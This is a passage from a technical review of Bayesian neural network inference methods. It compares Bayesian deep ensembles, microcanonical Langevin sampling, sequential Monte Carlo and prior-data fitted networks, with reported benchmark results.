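Sommer, Schulte and colleagues (2026), in *Towards E-Value Based Stopping Rules for Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, designed a stopping rule for chains that start from trained networks. After each draw, they divide the probability that the new weights give to a validation set by the probability under the trained network, and multiply a running product by this ratio. They stop the chain when the product reaches 100, which would limit false alarms to 1% if the draws were independent. Correlated ratios can make the product grow too fast, so they recommend keeping only widely spaced draws and treat the guarantee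 as approximate if correlation remains.

With 32 chains of a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, the rule stopped after 1.3 draws per chain on average. The resulting 43 draws had a log predictive density of −0.251, compared with −0.282 for the 32 trained networks and −0.235 for all 3,200 draws, so they achieved two thirds of the gain from using all 3,200. The rule stops this early because small improvements greatly increase its total. On 5,000 validation images, an average improvement of 0.001 in log probability multiplies the total by $e^5$, or 148, which is enough to stop at the first draw. The rule can therefore stop once sampling helps, even if there are not yet enough draws.

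The rule can also miss a benefit, because it compares single draws with the trained network, while the gain from sampling comes largely from averaging. On a task of predicting people's income bracket, the total did not reach the threshold in any of the 16 chains, so the rule recommended the plain ensemble. The average over all the draws still scored slightly better, at −0.300 against −0.305 for the ensemble.

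## Many short chains started from trained networks

Ten draws of a last layer take little compute, but they leave out the uncertainty in all the other weights. Since 2023, a group around David Rügamer at LMU Munich has worked on sampling all the weights with about as much compute as training takes. The group trains several copies of a network from different random starting points, as for a deep ensemble, and starts a Markov chain from each trained copy. Each chain runs a short warm-up and then keeps 100 or 1,000 draws. Predictions average over the draws from all the chains. The group calls the result a Bayesian deep ensemble.

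Training quickly finds weights that fit the data, whereas a chain that starts from random weights can get stuck before it reaches any. Sheinkman and Wade's NUTS runs, whose intervals were too narrow, did not start from trained networks. Starting the chains from separately trained networks puts them in different modes, so no chain has to cross the improbable regions in between. Each chain still needs a warm-up because the best-fitting weights are not where most of the posterior probability lies, but the warm-up can be short because the chain starts nearby. The chains are independent, so they can run at the same time on separate processors, while the draws within one chain have to come one after another.

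### How many chains the modes require

The posterior has far more modes than any set of chains could visit, but many of them represent the same function. In a layer of 128 tanh units, reordering the units or flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of any unit doesn't change the function the network computes. There are $128!$ orderings and $2^{128}$ choices of sign, so every set of weights has $128! \times 2^{128}$, or about $10^{254}$, equivalent copies.

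Wiese, Wimmer and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* that such copies do not matter for prediction under a standard Gaussian prior, so the chains only need to cover the modes that correspond to different functions.

They also derived a bound on how many chains that takes. Suppose there are three such modes, which a new chain reaches with probabilities of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. The bound gives 1,274 chains for a 99% chance of visiting all three. This is far more than necessary, because the bound uses only the expected number of chains needed, about 13, and an inequality that holds for any distribution with that mean. The probability that $n$ chains all miss the rarest mode is $0.92^n$, which is 43% for ten chains and falls below 1% at 56. Nobody knows the real number of modes or their probabilities, so these figures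 are only illustrative.

To test the idea, Wiese and colleagues took one draw from each of 1,274 NUTS chains and compared them with 1,274 draws from a single chain. On a network with three layers of 16 tanh units, the many chains had a much better log predictive density on the yacht data (3.31 against 0.15) and a somewhat better one on the airfoil data, which record the noise of aircraft wing sections (0.92 against 0.72). The single chain did better on building energy use, and the two were about level on most of the other six datasets. Deep ensembles scored close to −2 on all nine datasets, which suggests that their noise level was badly wrong. Later studies from the same group reported 0.02 and 0.19 for ensembles on the airfoil data, so the 2023 results are weak evidence of how ensembles compare with sampling.

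### Chains that die at the start

Those chains started from the prior, which works badly in larger networks. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran NUTS from random weights and counted how many chains predicted better than a linear regression. On two of the small datasets, no chains did with three layers of 32 ReLU units, while 31% and 39% did with tanh units. HMC with a fixed step size and path length beat the linear regression in only 1% of the experiments.

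They call this the "dying sampler" problem. Random weights can leave many ReLU units inactive. The chain then starts in a region of very low probability, its proposals land in the same region, and it never moves far from its starting point. Starting from trained networks avoided the problem in every ReLU network they tested.

Starting chains from trained networks also allowed a warm-up of 100 steps instead of 10,000. In networks with two layers of 16 ReLU units, ten draws per chain beat the ensemble of trained networks on five of six UCI datasets. On the airfoil data, the ensemble scored 0.19, compared with 0.50 for ten draws per chain and 0.58 for 1,000. On four of the six datasets, ten draws per chain gave roughly 80% to 90% of the gain over the ensemble that 1,000 draws gave.

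On the concrete-strength data, the prediction error rose from 0.32 for the ensemble to 0.40 with ten draws per chain and 0.70 with 100, then fell to 0.31 with 1,000. The error varied hugely between data splits. The log predictive density improved at every step. A few draws with extreme outputs would explain both the higher error and the better density, since they can ruin the average output but hardly lower the average of the probabilities.

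Sommer and colleagues also measured the coverage of predictive intervals on the airfoil data, though for tanh networks with a 10,000-step warm-up from random weights. Intervals from few draws or few chains were too narrow, and coverage came close to the stated levels as both numbers grew. This is the best evidence in this line of work that pooling chains corrects overly narrow intervals, but it doesn't show that ten draws and a 100-step warm-up would do the same.

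Checking convergence is harder with this method than with ordinary HMC. The chains are supposed to find different functions, so a high R-hat for the predictions may mean that the method is working. Sommer and colleagues therefore split each chain into four parts and compute R-hat among the parts. This shows whether a chain has settled where it is, but not whether the chains have missed a mode or whether each mode has its proper share of the draws. The shares are a concern because training finds some modes more easily than others.

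Their study gives some reason to think that the number of separate modes stays manageable. In a seven-layer network, the chains stayed in separate modes in the first layer but moved much more freely in the middle layers, so a larger network may not need proportionally more chains.

### A sampler that never changes speed

Even with a good start, NUTS spent far longer on sampling than on training. Sommer, Robnik and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, replaced it with microcanonical Langevin Monte Carlo, a sampler from physics. HMC's puck speeds up as it slides downhill and slows down as it climbs. The microcanonical puck always moves at the same speed, and the slope only turns it. If $u$ is its direction, a vector of length one, and $d$ is the number of weights, the motion is

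$$dw = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I - uu^\top)\Big(\frac{\nabla \log p(w \mid D)}{d-1}\,dt + \eta\,dB\Big)$$

The factor $I - uu^\top$ removes the part of each push that points along the current direction, which keeps the length of $u$ at one. The random noise $dB$ gradually randomizes the puck's direction. If the simulation is exact, the weights follow the posterior for any noise strength $\eta$, even zero, whereas HMC has to draw a fresh momentum at every iteration to achieve this.

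The sampler also has no accept-or-reject step, so it avoids the smaller and smaller steps that HMC needs as networks grow. Omitting that step biases the draws, but a slightly smaller step size reduces the bias a lot. Sommer and colleagues accept the remaining bias because they expect larger errors from the starting point and the limited number of draws. They control the bias by adjusting the step size until the energy fluctuates by a chosen amount per weight. This target falls from 0.5 to 0.1 during the warm-up, so the chain explores roughly at first and samples more precisely later.

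Each chain takes 50,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps and keeps every tenth or hundredth draw. Each step needs two gradients, so a chain always uses 120,000 gradients. A NUTS chain with 100 warm-up iterations and 1,000 draws can use more than a million gradients, and the number varies so much between chains that the slowest one delays the rest.

The table gives the results for two layers of 16 ReLU units. Sampling times come on top of the training time.

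| Dataset | Log predictive density: ensemble | NUTS | Microcanonical | Minutes: training | NUTS sampling | Microcanonical sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Bike sharing | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 5.7 | 48.3 | 5.4 |
| Concrete | −0.07 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Energy | 1.23 | 2.07 | 2.30 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Protein | −1.02 | −0.76 | −0.75 | 12.4 | 152.9 | 19.5 |
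| Yacht | 1.62 | 2.67 | 2.86 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The new sampler was eight to nine times as fast as NUTS on the two largest datasets, bike sharing and protein, and up to about three times as fast on the small ones, except for yacht, where it was slightly slower. It also had the best score on every dataset. But both samplers had the same prior and likelihood, so their scores should have been the same if both had sampled the posterior well. On energy and yacht, the scores differ by about 0.2, so at least one sampler had not converged there, unless the difference is due to variation between data splits.

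Pooling chains helped some networks much more than others. On Fashion-MNIST, a convolutional network with 7,452 weights scored −0.684 on average with a single chain, −0.430 with all chains pooled and −0.486 with the plain ensemble. One with 61,706 weights scored −0.225 with a single chain, −0.216 with all chains pooled and −0.227 with the ensemble. For one film-review classifier, sampling did not improve on the ensemble.

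When the chains stay in different modes, the number of chains limits the precision, however many draws each one yields. In the invented posterior from earlier, the output has a standard deviation of 0.1 within each mode, and the centres of the modes have a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of ten chains of 1,000 draws then has a standard error of about $0.3/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.095. Eleven independent draws from the whole posterior would give about as precise an average as these 10,000. The ends of a function interval also depend on where the ten modes happen to lie. Extra compute is therefore better used to add chains than to lengthen them.

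*bde* (Arvanitis, Aslanidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python package that makes the method easy to try on tables of data. The package runs both the training and the microcanonical sampling through the interface of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library.

### From full gradients to small batches

The microcanonical sampler still computes every gradient on the full training set, which is impractical for large datasets. Computing gradients on small batches adds noise, which in theory can replace the noise term in the sampler's equation if it is equally strong in every direction. Real gradient noise is much stronger for some weights than for others, and Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* that this uneven noise pulls the sampler away from the posterior.

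Their remedy is to estimate how noisy each weight's gradient is and rescale the weights to even out the noise. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian with correlated noise, the rescaling cut a measure of squared bias from 0.50 to 0.06, compared with 0.19 for SGLD. Some bias remains because the rescaling ignores correlations between the noise in different weights.

On a network with 428,000 weights, the sampler diverged at every step size tried. It now tracks how much the energy changes at each step and undoes any step whose change falls in the top 2% of the distribution predicted from recent steps. This guards against runaway chains but, unlike HMC's rejection rule, does not make the draws correct.

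When both made the same number of passes through the data, the rescaled sampler nearly matched the full-gradient version on airfoil (0.63 against 0.67) and bike sharing (0.22 against 0.23) but fell short on energy (2.02 against 2.20). The larger tests used a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million weights on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer with 22 million on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes.

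| Method | ResNet-18: accuracy | ResNet-18: log predictive density | Transformer: accuracy | Transformer: log predictive density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 90.0% | −0.303 | 76.9% | −0.986 |
| SGHMC | 91.0% | −0.291 | 75.8% | −0.784 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 91.4% | −0.258 | 76.4% | −0.782 |
| Microcanonical, small batches | 91.4% | −0.260 | 77.3% | −0.771 |

Cyclical SGLD, an older method, did as well as the new sampler on the ResNet-18 and almost as well on the transformer. Most of the gain over the ensemble therefore comes from sampling around the trained networks rather than from the choice of sampler. The new sampler's clearer advantage is that it is easier to tune. On a small language model, it improved on the ensemble at every starting step size across four orders of magnitude, while SGHMC failed badly at some of them.

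The CIFAR-10 ensemble is also a weak baseline. Shen and colleagues' ensemble of five ResNet-20 networks scored −0.198, better than anything in this table, with about a fortieth as many weights per network. The training set-ups differ, so this comparison can't be used to judge sampling itself, but a gain from −0.30 to −0.26 over a mediocre ensemble does not show that sampling would improve a good one.

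### Does sampling cost as much as training?

In *Position*, Emanuel Sommer and Rügamer claim that once each chain has a good starting point, sampling takes roughly as long as the training before it, where it used to take 10 or 100 times as long. Their main example is a network with three layers of 16 units on the airfoil data. A single chain of 1,000 draws matched an ensemble of 35 networks, which took longer to produce even with ten processor cores in parallel. They also collect results from larger models, including the ResNet-18 and the transformer. For a convolutional network with 73 million weights, sampling had a negative log-likelihood of 0.31, against 0.56 for stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from the end of training. Another result is for a language model used to detect unfamiliar text.

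The timings only partly support the claim. In the 2025 table, sampling took 0.95 to 4 times as long as training, and it was as fast on only one of the six datasets. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, co-authored by Sommer and Rügamer, used longer chains. A sampled member took 12 times as long as a plain one on airfoil and 8 times as long on a small radar-signal classification task.

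In that paper, ten sampled members still beat 125 plain networks on the airfoil dataset with about the same compute. Ensembles stop improving after a few dozen members, so the extra networks added little and sampling was a better use of the time. This is a stronger argument for sampling than equal compute alone, though it rests on small networks and small datasets.

The claim is also unlikely to hold for larger datasets when the sampler uses full gradients. Sommer and colleagues timed their 2025 sampler on subsets of the protein data, and the time grew with the square of the number of observations, probably because the hardware ran short of fast memory. Ordinary training time usually grows in proportion to the amount of data. Small batches avoid this problem but add more bias.

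Sommer and Rügamer advocate this approach, and most of the evidence for it comes from their own group. They acknowledge its main weakness, which is that nobody can show that the chains have converged in a network of this size. They write that sampling "clearly remains an approximate method", but defend it because it predicts better than more rigid approximations. That defence is reasonable if the goal is good predictions, but weaker if the goal is an interval that reflects the posterior, because a worse approximation of the posterior can predict better.

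### The price of prediction

Sampling happens once, but every prediction has to run all the stored networks. Ten chains of 1,000 draws require 10,000 passes through the network for each batch of inputs, and ten processor cores reduce the waiting time to that of 1,000 passes. According to Sommer and Rügamer, predictions from recent sampled networks take up to 1,000 times as long as those from a single network, even after such parallel processing. They consider this the main practical obstacle now.

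Thinning is the usual way to reduce the number of draws, but they advise against it because keeping every tenth draw, for example, ignores which draws are informative and permanently discards the rest. They recommend saving all the draws to disk, where space is cheap, and compressing them afterwards. One could select the most useful draws, weight some more heavily than others, or train a generative model to produce new sets of network weights. Compression can also correct for modes that have too many or too few draws, which thinning cannot do.

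The disk space needed depends on the size of the network. At four bytes per weight, 10,000 draws take 80 megabytes for a network with 2,000 weights and about 450 gigabytes for the ResNet-18. A research group can store 450 gigabytes, but loading them for every prediction is awkward. The microcanonical ensembles keep only every tenth or hundredth draw. Thinning loses little when the draws are strongly correlated, as the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9 showed, so the case against it is strongest when they are nearly independent.

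The best way to compress draws depends on their purpose. Sommer and Rügamer remark that estimating average predictions takes fewer, and possibly different, draws than estimating tail probabilities. Even a compressed set that reproduces the average prediction perfectly could have lost the extreme draws that determine a 90% interval. The endpoints of intervals computed from compressed draws are therefore worth checking against the full collection. No standard set of stored draws exists yet for testing compression methods, and Sommer and Rügamer would like the field to build one.

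### Running HMC on the weights that matter

A different way to save compute is to sample fewer weights. Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025), in *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks and Neural Operators*, first fit MFVI to the whole network. From each weight's fitted standard deviation $\sigma_i$, they then estimate how much the weight contributes to the variance of the predictions:

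$$S_i^2 = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\frac{\partial f(x_j)}{\partial w_i}\Big)^2$$

The sum runs over the $N$ training inputs, with the derivative taken at the MFVI means. A weight scores high if it is uncertain and the output depends strongly on it. HMC samples the highest-scoring weights that together account for 90% of the total score, and the others stay fixed at their MFVI means.

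In a network that learned the solutions of Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, sampling 28,214 of the 172,401 weights was enough. In a model of the pressure on a cone in hypersonic flow, sampling 840 of 16,321 was enough. With the same step size on the Burgers problem, HMC accepted 87% of proposals when it sampled the reduced set and 10% when it sampled every weight. A draw took 6.3 seconds with the reduced set and 13.9 seconds with every weight, partly because the full network required a slower variant of HMC. At an equal acceptance rate, the reduced set allowed steps five times as large.

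Accuracy is less convincing. On the Burgers problem, the average prediction had a relative error of 7.5%, twice the 3.8% of the MFVI fit that the method started from. Full HMC was not feasible there, so the only direct check of the intervals comes from small networks. In one with 141 weights, sampling 79 of them gave intervals much closer to full HMC's than MFVI did, including wider intervals in a gap in the data. The wider intervals are encouraging because the score measures each weight's influence only at the training inputs and relies on MFVI's standard deviations, so it could leave out a weight that matters mainly between clusters of data.

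The two stages can also need different settings. Thiagarajan and colleagues found that, with little data and a large network, MFVI trained better under a small assumed noise level and HMC converged better under a large one. Changing the noise level between the stages would change the posterior.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo works with a population of weight sets, called particles, instead of chains. Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, start the particles at random draws from the prior and bring in the data gradually. At stage $j$ the target is

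$$p(w)\,p(D \mid w)^{\lambda_j},$$

where $\lambda_j$ rises from 0 to 1. At each stage, the algorithm gives every particle a weight according to how well it fits the newly added share of the likelihood. It then redraws the population in proportion to these weights, so good particles multiply and bad ones disappear. A few HMC steps spread the duplicates apart again.

Several populations of particles can run on separate machines without communicating. Each population produces an estimate of $p(D)$, the denominator in Bayes' rule, and the final average weights the populations by these estimates. Bayesian deep ensembles that pool their chains equally have no such correction. Liang and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the total number of particles. With many short HMC chains, by contrast, adding chains averages out the random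 error but not the bias left by a short warm-up, so the warm-up has to get longer as the number of chains grows.

Extra machines help only up to a point, because each particle needs a minimum number of sequential steps. Liang and colleagues estimate that this minimum takes more than ten times the computation of training one network. They test shorter runs on 1,200 images of the handwritten digits 0 to 7. Except for the long HMC run, every method in the table made about 170 passes through the data, and each population or ensemble had ten members.

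| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Single trained network | 92.3% | 0.253 |
| Deep ensemble | 92.4% | 0.246 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo from the prior | 79.7% | 0.623 |
| Short HMC chains from the prior | 78.4% | 1.273 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, anchored | 92.2% | 0.267 |
| Short HMC chains, anchored | 93.0% | 0.233 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, anchored, eight populations | 93.3% | 0.226 |
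| Long HMC run | 93.6% | 0.222 |

The anchored versions replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on a trained network, with a tenth of the original variance. They recover the lost accuracy, and with eight populations the method comes close to the long HMC run. It also beats an ensemble of 80 networks, which had a negative log-likelihood of 0.239.

Anchoring changes the sampler's target distribution. The training data determine the centre of the new prior and are used again in the likelihood, so even a perfect sampler would not produce the original posterior. The particles also all gather around a single trained network, so they no longer cover several modes. Liang and colleagues suggest anchoring each population to a different trained network, which would restore some of that coverage. A Bayesian deep ensemble uses training only to choose where its chains start and keeps the original prior,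 so in principle longer chains would bring it closer to the original posterior.

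## Networks trained to output the predictive distribution without sampling

For each new dataset, every method so far trains a network, finds or samples plausible weights, and averages their predictions. A *prior-data fitted network* (PFN) does most of its computation once, before it receives any real data. It is a transformer that takes a whole training set and a new input, and outputs an approximation to the posterior predictive distribution for that input. The transformer's weights stay fixed at prediction time, and it never produces weights for the Bayesian neural network whose predictions it approximates.

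### Learning to predict from simulated datasets

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*. To imitate a Bayesian neural network, they draw its weights from the prior, draw some inputs, and run them through the network to get outcomes. A transformer receives some of the input-outcome pairs, plus the inputs of the others, and outputs a distribution for each missing outcome. The loss is the negative log probability that the transformer gave to the true outcomes. After one gradient step, they discard the dataset and simulate a new one.

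The order of the training pairs doesn't affect the output, and the predictions for different new inputs don't influence one another. The number of training pairs varies between simulations so that one transformer learns to handle datasets of different sizes.

A coin example shows why this leads to Bayesian predictions. Suppose the prior makes every probability of heads between 0 and 1 equally likely. Among simulated datasets that begin with three heads, the next toss is heads four times in five, because most of these datasets come from coins that favour heads. Bayes' rule also gives 4/5, and a predictor scored by log probability does best by outputting it.

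In general, let $p$ be the exact posterior predictive distribution and $q$ the transformer's output. The average loss over simulated datasets is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(y_* \mid x_*, D)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x_*, D}\Big[\mathbb{H}[p] + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\Big]$$

The entropy $\mathbb{H}[p]$ depends only on the prior, so training can reduce only the KL divergence, which is zero when $q = p$. A real transformer's KL divergence stays above zero because its size and training time are limited. The loss is also an average over the prior, so datasets that the prior rarely generates have little influence on it.

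HMC needs a formula for prior times likelihood, while a PFN only needs a program that simulates datasets. A PFN's prior can therefore include quantities that are awkward to sample with HMC, such as the number of layers in the Bayesian neural network.

### Reading a 90% interval off the output

For regression, Müller and colleagues divide the range of outcomes into bins, and the transformer gives each bin a probability. They choose the bins so that outcomes simulated from the prior land in each equally often. To find the 5% point, one adds up the probabilities from the left until they reach 5%. If the bins below 1.0 hold 3% and the next bin, from 1.0 to 1.2, holds 4%, the 5% point is halfway through that bin, at 1.1. The 95% point works the same way. TabICLv2, an open PFN for tabular data, outputs 999 quantiles instead of bins, so its 90% interval runs from the 50th to the 950th quantile.

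The calculation involves no random draws, so it has no Monte Carlo error, and finding the ends of an interval takes no more computation than finding the mean. It still has approximation error, some of it from the width of the bins. If the data narrow the outcome to a hundredth of its prior range, only about ten of 1,000 bins cover the remaining range.

A PFN trained on noisy outcomes gives predictive intervals but not function intervals. To get function intervals, one would have to train it on the noise-free outputs, which are available from the simulator. *Fitting Bayesian stable isotope mixing models in under a second* (2026) does something similar, using a PFN that outputs distributions over a model's parameters instead of its outcomes.

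### The 2021 comparison with NUTS

Müller and colleagues compared a PFN with NUTS and Bayes by Backprop, a form of MFVI, on two Bayesian networks. One had 3 inputs and layers of 5 units, and the other had 8 inputs and layers of 64 units. They used 100 simulated datasets with 100 training points each. To reach the same negative log-likelihood, Bayes by Backprop took 1,000 times as long as the PFN, and NUTS took 10,000 times as long.

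These times exclude training the transformer, which took at most a few days on one graphics card for any PFN in the paper. NUTS ran as a single chain on an ordinary processor, where it was faster than on a graphics card. The speed advantage holds for someone with many small datasets and one prior, but it is much smaller for someone with a single dataset.

The likelihoods are weaker evidence of accuracy than they seem. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* that the MCMC reference in this earlier work scored worse than the PFN. On average over datasets simulated from the prior, no method can beat the exact posterior predictive distribution, so the sampler must have been some way from the posterior, and beating it doesn't show how close the PFN was. The 2021 evidence from Gaussian processes is stronger, because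 their posterior predictive distribution has an exact formula, and the PFN's 95% intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones.

### A stronger reference in October 2026

Hülskamp and colleagues belong to the Munich group that developed the warm-started microcanonical sampler, which they used as their reference. They could not use the priors of current PFNs for tabular data, which generate the inputs and the outcome together from random causal graphs. The likelihood under these priors has no usable formula because some nodes of the graph stay hidden and others become categories.

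They took realistic inputs from such a prior, or plain Gaussian ones, and generated two-class labels for them with a Bayesian neural network. The network had four inputs and two hidden layers of 8 or 16 ReLU units, giving 121 or 369 weights with standard normal priors. They pretrained versions of TabICLv2 with about 2 to 9 million weights on 3.2 million simulated tables each, then tested them on 512 new tasks for each hidden-layer width, with 4 to 4,096 training points.

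For each task, the reference pooled 24 chains from separately trained networks, with the sampler's usual 50,000 warm-up and 10,000 sampling steps. Keeping every tenth draw gave 24,000 draws per task. The negative log-likelihood on held-out points improved with more chains and levelled off after about 12. More chains of this kind would therefore add little, but this doesn't show that each mode has its proper share of the draws.

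The pooled chains scored slightly better than the PFN, so they were slightly closer to the exact posterior predictive distribution. The score supports this conclusion because the weights behind every task come from the prior, which makes the model correct. The difference between two methods' log scores, averaged over tasks, then equals the difference between their KL divergences from the exact distribution. In the one-dimensional regressions, a better score was misleading because it came from a single curve.

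The PFN's distance from the reference looks larger when compared with the variation between chains. The table gives the KL divergence from the pooled reference for the PFN and for a single chain. Its columns separate PFNs pretrained on datasets with row counts drawn uniformly between 16 and 4,608 from those pretrained with log-uniform row counts, which include many more small datasets.

| Largest PFN, 16 units per layer | Uniform sizes | Mostly small tables |
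|---|---|---|
| Divergence at 64 training points, relative to one chain | 1.7 times | 3.0 times |
| Divergence at 4,096 training points, relative to one chain | 5.5 times | 11 times |
| Inputs where the PFN lies outside the range of all 24 chains, at 4,096 points | over a third | two thirds |

A single chain of 1,000 draws was therefore closer to the reference than the PFN was. The comparison slightly favours the chain, since it is one of the 24 in the reference. The rising ratios don't imply that the PFN's absolute error grew, because chains tend to agree more closely as data accumulate.

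Most of the divergence came from a small share of inputs, spread across many tasks. The worst 10% of inputs accounted for 60–66% of the total at 64 training points and over 80% at 1,024 or more, while the worst 10% of tasks accounted for at most a third. Hülskamp and colleagues report that these inputs lie near the boundary between the classes. The chains also disagree most there, so at any one input it is hard to separate the PFN's error from the reference's.

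### Inputs the transformer rarely saw

The PFN was least accurate on the dataset sizes it had been trained on least. It deviated most from the reference on very small datasets when the pretraining sizes were uniformly distributed, and on large datasets when pretraining used mostly small ones.

Hülskamp and colleagues tested the PFN on unusual inputs by multiplying Gaussian inputs by 1.5, 2 or 3 and generating labels from the same Bayesian network. The prior over weights doesn't depend on the inputs, so the correct output was still the posterior predictive distribution that the PFN had learned to approximate. With 64 or more training points, the gap between the PFN and the sampler grew with the multiplier. At 4,096 points, it was larger than the gap between the sampler and an oracle that knew the true weights.

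Scaling by 3 is a severe test. A point with four Gaussian inputs typically lies about 6 units from the origin after scaling, and only about 3 in ten million unscaled points lie that far out. A sampler doesn't have this weakness, because it computes the posterior for whatever inputs it receives.

### Calibrated but different from the posterior

With 64 or more training points, both the PFN and the reference had a calibration slope within 0.03 of 1, so neither was overconfident or underconfident on average. Hülskamp and colleagues stress that a slope near 1 doesn't mean the PFN's predictions are close to the posterior predictive distribution.

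Suppose the posterior predictive probability of class 1 is 0.9 for half the inputs and 0.1 for the other half. A predictor that gives 0.5 for every input is perfectly calibrated, since half of the cases are class 1, but it differs from the posterior predictive probability by 0.4 on every input. Calibration is measured over groups of predictions, so errors in opposite directions within a group cancel. Detecting them requires an input-by-input comparison, like the one with the chains.

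In a regression version with 8 units per layer, the PFN was further from the sampler on log-likelihood than on the continuous ranked probability score, which compares cumulative distributions. This was mostly because the density was computed from 999 quantiles. The density between two neighbouring quantiles is 0.001 divided by the distance between them. If they should be 0.002 apart and one is off by 0.001, the density can double, although the end of an interval would move by only 0.001. The gap in continuous ranked probability score is therefore more relevant for reading off intervals.

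The remaining gap came from tasks with little noise and a moderate amount of data. On these tasks, the PFN's median was further from the true curve than the sampler's, and its predictive distribution was correspondingly wider. Noise hid the difference in the other tasks. With the most data, the pooled chains were too spread out on low-noise tasks and the PFN scored better, so the reference also has errors.

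### What changes when the transformer is trained again

A PFN gives the same answer every time, but another pretrained with a different random seed gives a slightly different answer. Two small TabICLv2 models that differed in this way chose different classes for 9.1% of test points, and much more pretraining data reduced this disagreement only to 7.6%. Increasing the model size from 1.5 to 9 million weights reduced the disagreement from 7.5% to 5.9% on a set of real classification tasks.

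Averaging independently pretrained PFNs removes part of this error. Ensembles of four or eight had a log predictive density 1.7–3.1% better than that of their average member. Sampling the transformer's weights around each member with a small-batch version of the microcanonical sampler added at most 0.42% more. Disagreement between members is also a useful warning sign that needs no labels, but it doesn't reveal errors that all members share.

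### The case for PFNs and their limits

*Position: The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted* (2025), by Samuel Müller, David Rügamer and three co-authors, argues for this approach and predicts that PFNs will dominate most applications of Bayesian prediction. Its main argument is that computing power for pretraining is growing faster than the supply of real data, and simulated data let people use that power on problems where data are scarce. The best-known example is TabPFN. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 5 seconds than other methods did after 4 hours of tuning. Rügamer also co-wrote the 2026 *Position* paper that argues for sampling.

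Müller and Rügamer accept that MCMC, unlike PFNs, becomes exact with enough computation, but they argue that PFNs will still replace it for prediction, though not for inference in general. This is plausible for small datasets, where good chains take a long time to run, but the October 2026 results show that a sampler given a lot of computation is still more accurate on networks small enough to sample.

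Dataset size limits these networks because a transformer's attention compares every pair of training points, so its computation grows with the square of their number. The number of layers can also grow with the dataset, as in the transformer that Kang, Lee and Cheng (2026) constructed in *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context*. Predicting with a Gaussian process means solving a system with as many equations as training points. Their transformer solves it by repeated correction, with one correction per layer, and then converts the mean and variance into bin probabilities. The corrections converge more slowly as the dataset grows, so the number of layers needed in this construction grows in proportion to the number of points.

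The construction proves what a transformer can compute, but not that pretraining will produce that computation. In experiments, though, greater depth and a wider range of pretraining sizes both improved predictions and 90% intervals on larger datasets. The attention weights also had to sum to one. Without this constraint, a version pretrained on 64 to 128 points failed outside that range, while the constrained version was stable from 40 to 200.

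Some failures come from the architecture. The original PFN can't solve the coin problem if the number of identical tosses varies, because its attention averages over examples, and the average of five identical examples equals the average of fifty. The second version of TabPFN works around this by adding random noise columns at prediction time. PFNs are also slow at predicting many new inputs, unless the software stores its processing of the training set.

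The prior is harder to change than with HMC, because a new prior requires pretraining the transformer again rather than editing the model and rerunning the chain. It is also harder to know which real datasets a simulated prior covers. More data may not solve this, because the influence of a PFN's prior need not disappear, according to theoretical work cited in *SelectPFN* (2026). In Hülskamp and colleagues' tests, full-size PFNs disagreed about four times as much on real datasets outside the scope of their prior as on those within it.

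Accurate inference also still matters with a better prior. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) compared standard priors for Bayesian neural networks with priors learned from related datasets. The learned priors almost always improved predictions, but the approximation methods still differed considerably.

PFN intervals have done reasonably well in direct tests of coverage. *Subsurface schematisation from sparse CPT data using the tabular foundation model TabPFN* (2026) reconstructs soil layers from a few probe measurements. TabPFN's 90% intervals covered 89.2% of the values in 4,000 synthetic sections, compared with 13.9% for Monte Carlo dropout in a different network. Results in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) are less favourable. On nine problems, intervals taken directly from TabPFN covered 88% to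 95% of cases, while methods that adjust the intervals using held-out data covered about 95% on all nine.

### Approximating the predictive distribution with Laplace's method

The self-supervised Laplace approximation of Rodemann and colleagues also avoids drawing weights, but it works with an ordinary network and needs no pretraining on simulated data. It starts from an exact identity: the posterior predictive probability of an outcome $y_*$ is the probability of the data with $y_*$ added, divided by the probability of the data without it. Both are integrals over all weights, and Laplace's method approximates each from the best-fitting weights and the curvature there:

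$$\log p(y_* \mid x_*, D) \approx \log\frac{p(D, y_* \mid \tilde w)\,p(\tilde w)}{p(D \mid \hat w)\,p(\hat w)} - \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{|\tilde J|}{|J|}$$

Here $\hat w$ are the best weights for the original data, $\tilde w$ are the best weights after refitting with the extra point, and $J$ and $\tilde J$ are the corresponding curvature matrices. An outcome gets a low probability if fitting it makes the network fit the rest of the data much worse.

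Refitting for each prediction takes a lot of computation, so Rodemann and colleagues also propose a shortcut that uses $\hat w$ for every prediction. They justify it by proving that adding one point to the dataset changes the weights by an amount inversely proportional to the dataset's size.

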